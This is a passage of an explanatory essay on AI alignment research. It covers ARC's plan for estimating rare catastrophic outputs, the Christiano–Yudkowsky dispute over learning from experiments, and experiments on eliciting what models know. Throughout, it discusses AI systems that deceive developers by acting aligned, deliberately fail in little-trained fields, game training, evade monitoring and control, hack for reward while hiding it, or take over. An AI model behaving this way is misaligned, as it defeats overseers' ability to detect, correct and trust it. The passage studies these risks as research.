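One reader of the overview compared ARC with Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from ideas related to cellular automata. The reader thought heuristic arguments were useful but saw little evidence that such a large plan should be built on them. In its reply, ARC did not claim to fully rebut this, and it conceded that it had sometimes focused on too specific a version of the idea.

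### Competing with sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave itself a more definite goal. *Competing with sampling* starts with a simple safety scheme. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that make catastrophe more likely, and train the model to make it less likely. The scheme has two weaknesses. A smart model might fool the detector, and random tests would almost never find a rare catastrophe. ARC concentrated on the second problem.

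Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who tested the whole system on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million samples, or 3 million in total. This works only if the conditions are independent. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

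ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that using knowledge of structure can always do at least as well as sampling. If a sampler runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of parameters, that would let an algorithm match this accuracy in about the same time without sampling. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires that the explanation work on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

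The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must follow ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs (about a million possibilities), and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation would answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for every input it hasn't checked. This caution seems excessive for an ordinary program, but a deceptive AI may behave well on exactly the inputs that people try.

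These explanations are meant for algorithms to use, not for people to read, so one could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. One of ARC's counterexamples in 2021 was that gradient descent might learn more efficiently than any process people can follow. ARC now hopes to build an explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation, without requiring anyone to follow it.

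The clearest success so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made of successive layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that is substantially more efficient than random sampling, both in theory and in experiments. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as means, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer. The networks have random weights. They are a reasonable place to start, but they contain none of the learned structure that would make a trained model dangerous.

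### What is still missing

Michael Winer described the whole plan in June 2026, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would watch a model during training, record new structure as it forms, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. Watching the training matters because cryptographers think a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. Winer thinks a model's weights could hide things in the same way.

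The plan needs estimators that work on many kinds of network, ways to identify learned structure, a way to handle real-world data, and something to align the model to. ARC has made the most progress on the estimators. It does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of learned structure, and Winer says continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real data.

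Winer calls the question of what to align AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. The version he finds most plausible resembles the indirect normativity of the cake plan, with an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. He expects it will be years before he can test methods for this. In 2021, ARC thought much of the difficulty lay in ELK rather than in this question, but five years later the scoring step has still only been sketched.

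Anomaly detection, the later approach to the problem of hacked cameras, is now optional and mostly on hold. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can spell it out. But ARC has not abandoned ELK's aim of using what the model knows. Winer hopes the estimator will receive every fact the model learns, without anyone having to question the model, so that a plan based on science unknown to humans would still raise the estimated risk.

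In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (May 2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explained why he had become skeptical. One of his main objections concerns what ARC calls capacity allocation, which means using an explanation's limited capacity on whatever matters for the behavior in question. He considers this crucial for explaining anything interesting, and writes that "it seems extremely hard, and we don't know how to do it". Another difficulty is that some facts inside a model may have no deeper explanation than that they fit the data. Hilton's overview gives the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess.

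The Alignment Research Center recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans. Winer notes that the posts predate the recent progress and omit much of what is now central. According to a 2026 comment quoted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC now treats purely computational systems as a separate problem, where it could not excuse failure by calling everything an empirical regularity. This makes the agenda easier to test, but it does not answer the objection about capacity allocation, because a random network has no learned behavior to single out for explanation.

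Christiano now thinks the root of the alignment problem is that neural networks are incomprehensible. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. Because people don't know why a network succeeds, they can't tell which new situations will make it fail or see from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. ARC's candidate for the central difficulty has changed from translating what a model knows, in 2021, to explaining why it does what it does, in 2026. A solution could be used, among other things, to get models to report honestly what they know.

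ARC's plan depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results, and he thinks trained networks are more complex than the systems they study but not fundamentally different. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behavior is not much harder than finding the network by training. Mathematicians have been able to explain by hand the phenomena they discovered by hand, so he hopes gradient descent can also explain what it finds. He thinks the second assumption is less than 50% likely to be true.

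He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower that risk from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

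## How much can be learned from experiment

Christiano (2022) wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. The first disagreement he lists is about whether alignment researchers can learn as engineers usually do, by trying things and fixing what breaks. He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because nobody could undo a bad enough failure. But he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then, and that Yudkowsky often treats the need to succeed on the first critical try as if it ruled this out.

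*AGI Ruin* accepts that people can learn from weaker systems. The dispute is about how much of what they learn will still hold once a failure would be irreversible.

### Why earlier lessons might not hold

Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that good behavior in those systems has to carry over to conditions nobody has tested. Some problems may not show up in weak systems. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers by acting aligned. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem appears at a typical point, about half of the others will first appear later, in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to create the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee the right ones and find solutions that also work on the real versions.

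Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it is strong enough. Every test happens Before, but alignment has to hold After. They compare this to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch.

In a later comment, Yudkowsky denied that he wants to solve alignment on paper. He doubts that anyone can solve it by adjusting systems "weak enough to be passively safe", but he doesn't think paper solutions will work either. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before going on.

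### What Christiano grants

Christiano agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. An AI that writes excellent code will sell even if nobody knows what it would do given a chance to seize power. In most fields, failures force people to fix what is wrong, and this eventually settles their arguments about method. With alignment, nothing will force anyone to solve the problem until it is too late, so people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He also thinks no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of iteration.

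Christiano also grants that, past some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all do well in training, because doing well is how an AI keeps its influence. A good record in training is therefore weak evidence about what a capable model wants.

Christiano thinks all this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has less effect on the scientific one. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability (understanding what happens inside a network) that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. They can make progress on these even though nothing forces companies to wait for the results.

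### Is there one obstacle or many?

Several of Christiano's disagreements bear on whether a single difficulty can block everything else. He thinks researchers can study deceptive alignment in advance. He accepts that anyone who fails to solve it won't notice the problems behind it, but says this barely changes the overall odds, because failing to solve it would kill them anyway and anyone who solves it can go on to study the rest. This is a good answer if the remaining problems appear while systems are still weak enough to correct. If they first appear in a system that can already take over, researchers won't get another try, even if they have solved deception.

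He also expects capability to arrive in steps. Developers keep training a model as it gets smarter, so they don't need good behavior to persist through one huge leap in intelligence. A model also couldn't easily hide its abilities, because training favors models that do impressive things. Before any AI can build molecular nanotechnology, there should be AIs that do something slightly less impressive.

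Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, disputed this in a review of the post for the forum LessWrong. She argued that if developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with little, it could fail on purpose in the second field, where there is less training to correct it. More generally, she thinks experiments are most valuable when people have a theory for extrapolating from them, and that deep learning lacks such a theory.

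Christiano is also hopeful because he expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will greatly speed up alignment research too. This would not make the problem go away, but it would weaken the argument that alignment research must fall behind once AI improves itself. Kosoy replies that it may be much easier to write down a training objective for capabilities research than for alignment research.

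In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that people can train powerful systems to imitate human thought, but said that in the limit this just produces a powerful optimizer that figures out how to imitate humans. Christiano answered that the important question is whether a misaligned optimizer appears before or after superhuman behavior. He said existing language models seemed to optimize mainly by copying human optimization, and he thought even odds on which comes first were a more reasonable starting point.

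AI help is useful only if people can tell good help from bad. Christiano thinks they usually can, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development. Kosoy doubts this holds for the long informal arguments that alignment research produces, because a reader may have to learn a new way of reasoning to follow one, and can't do that by checking small pieces separately. Checking also fails in the SmartVault example, where nobody can tell from the actions or the video that the diamond is gone.

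Christiano can hold both views because his central plan doesn't rely on checking being easy. He writes that he assumes in his research that almost everything goes wrong, but that much of the chance of survival comes from worlds where the problem is easier. He says alignment hopes "can be disjunctive", so only one of them has to work. He adds that people will certainly be trying to solve alignment, whereas AIs will be trying to cause trouble only if people have already failed at a good part of it.

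Kosoy counters with an argument she credits to Yudkowsky. If a rocket's designers have overlooked something important, the oversight is far more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. When the target is narrow, unknowns mostly lower the chance of hitting it. One commenter takes a middle position, arguing that even the best possible use of experiments might prevent only the embarrassing failures and leave a few unforeseen ones that nobody survives.

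In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano claims that ARC's ELK report describes at least ten difficulties comparable to the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He lists ten from memory and thinks about half overlap with Yudkowsky's. He considers the others, if anything, more important because they arise in realistic alignment strategies.

Most of the ten are familiar from the SmartVault, such as tampering that people could never recognize and reporters that copy human errors. Another is that an action may have no consequences people can understand until many years later, when the world may be too complex for them to judge. The last concerns models that search for policies themselves. If developers penalize slow answers to encourage honesty, the model's best strategy may be to search internally for a policy that answers slowly, because such a policy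 is quicker to find. The time penalty would then reward the policies it was meant to discourage.

When a commenter complained that the report had no central list of difficulties, Christiano replied that it was about "one central problem" and arranged the difficulties around attempts to solve that problem. He therefore saw a common problem behind at least ten difficulties that were in Yudkowsky's list or comparable to those in it, but he did not think a single idea had to solve them all.

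### Testing whether models will say what they know

Researchers can study ELK experimentally because language models often contain information that their outputs leave out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In one of their twelve datasets, the model judged whether sums were correct. For 23 + 45, it was trained to accept 68 when the prompt contained Alice and 78 when it contained Bob, because the systematic mistake was to make the first digit one too high.

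The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize true statements. In the main test, the probes learned only from Alice's easy questions and had to work on Bob's hard ones. The score was the chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, which gives

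gap recovered = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75% with unrounded scores. The best method recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. The researchers also built a detector that learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions alone, a simple version of the anomaly detection Christiano had proposed a year earlier. Its best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

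These models still represented the truth internally when they had been trained to output something else, which is encouraging for ELK. But probes on the later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth, so the choice of layer mattered. The researchers had also planted the falsehoods themselves and knew every answer. They explain that this was necessary because they could not have measured progress on questions where human experts struggle.

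*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines falsehoods that the researchers had not planted. Chinese developers train Qwen3 models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer truthfully anyway, so they evidently contain the information. The researchers used 90 questions to test ways of getting truthful answers more often. Three techniques worked most reliably: having the model continue a plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. A censored model was also nearly as good as an uncensored one at identifying its own false answers.

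No technique removed every false answer. Casademunt and colleagues could count those that remained because they had over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model to check against. They also preferred questions that the censored models sometimes answered truthfully, and it might be harder to get the truth from a model that had never revealed it.

The closest test to ELK uses a model that knows more than the people judging it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) labeled data without human answers. Their algorithm looks for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. It correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, matching the accuracy of training on the correct answers. Human judges were right an estimated 60% of the time. Researchers could check the results because the bloggers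 had reported their own gender.

The five human judges' labels were perfectly consistent but often wrong, so consistency alone does not rule out a human simulator. The method also depends on the right concept standing out to the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where another feature stands out more than truth. They took pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When given statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method sorted them according to political leaning, even when the prompt asked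 about factual correctness.

A method that follows a character's opinion instead of the truth makes much the same mistake as a human simulator. Canavan and colleagues caught this mistake because they had the right answers. They warn that where nobody has the answers, a method could fail silently until it fails catastrophically. They also left out scheming models, which might deliberately interfere with attempts to question them.

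In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why good results on checkable questions can't guarantee honesty. They imagine an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect and is always right during training. As in the SmartVault example, an honest model and one that simulates the engineer both get perfect scores. If the engineer would be wrong about some code outside the training set, and the training method doesn't favor one equally capable model over another, training may produce the simulator.

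The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training favors neither model. Real training methods may favor one, and developers might use the model's internals as well as its answers. The theorem therefore rules out certainty that training will produce an honest model, but an honest model could still be the likely result. The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address ontology identification. A more pessimistic companion result is that if the engineer makes mistakes during training and a model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every fully capable model will simulate the engineer.

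Christiano was right that people can learn from experiments before the critical try, since these teams found out which methods fail and often why. But they still have to extrapolate to questions whose answers nobody knows, and Yudkowsky distrusts that step.

### What Christiano expects in 2026

Christiano now thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks many of them would fail together. Very capable models might all end up training-gaming, doing whatever training is likely to reward, however developers arrange the details of training. No adjustment to those details would then give the models better motives. Monitoring and control would both break down once people can't recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. This weakens his 2022 argument from disjunctive hopes, because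 having many methods helps less if they depend on the same fact.

He has also become less confident that watching existing methods fail will suggest how to fix them, and he wouldn't bet on it. One model might try to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward, and a smarter one might try to take over the US government. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between the first case and the second. Researchers who wait for the second may learn little that they couldn't have worked out from the first.

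Christiano still supports experiment. He thinks scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, and says he underrated it in 2016. He also wants a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods alongside it, in case the existing ones only postpone the problem.

He is also more guarded in his hopes for AI help. He worries that when people need it most, AI systems' strategic and conceptual work may still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. People may also struggle to understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar area quickly enough to trust it. That qualifies his 2022 claim that checking is easier than generating, because checking can be easier and still take too long. He hasn't given up on AI help, though. In the introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people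 control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving.

The biggest change is that there is less time left for experiments. In the comments on his 2022 post, Christiano guessed about a 15% chance of a technological singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A commenter replied that a shorter timeline should make Christiano expect less progress on interpretability and fewer useful warnings. In November 2026, he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

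In his September statement, Christiano explained how this could happen. Once AI research is fully automated, every improvement in AI also improves the researchers. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. This is consistent with his 2022 post, where he saw a real chance that AI would transform the world within months of having a large impact. But trial and error needs time between trials, and he now thinks there may be very little.

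His risk estimates reflect this. In November, two months after he estimated a 4% chance of a loss of control within a year, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He said it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

Two of Christiano's claims from 2022 have held up. He said that reality would not force companies to solve alignment, and he now writes that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that people would see relevant failures before the critical try. He thinks recent incidents suggest that models trained for reward may undermine human control and hide that they did so. Developers can train against the bad behavior they catch, but he worries that this may teach a model to avoid getting caught, and he thinks evidence from the last few years has made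 that outcome more likely.
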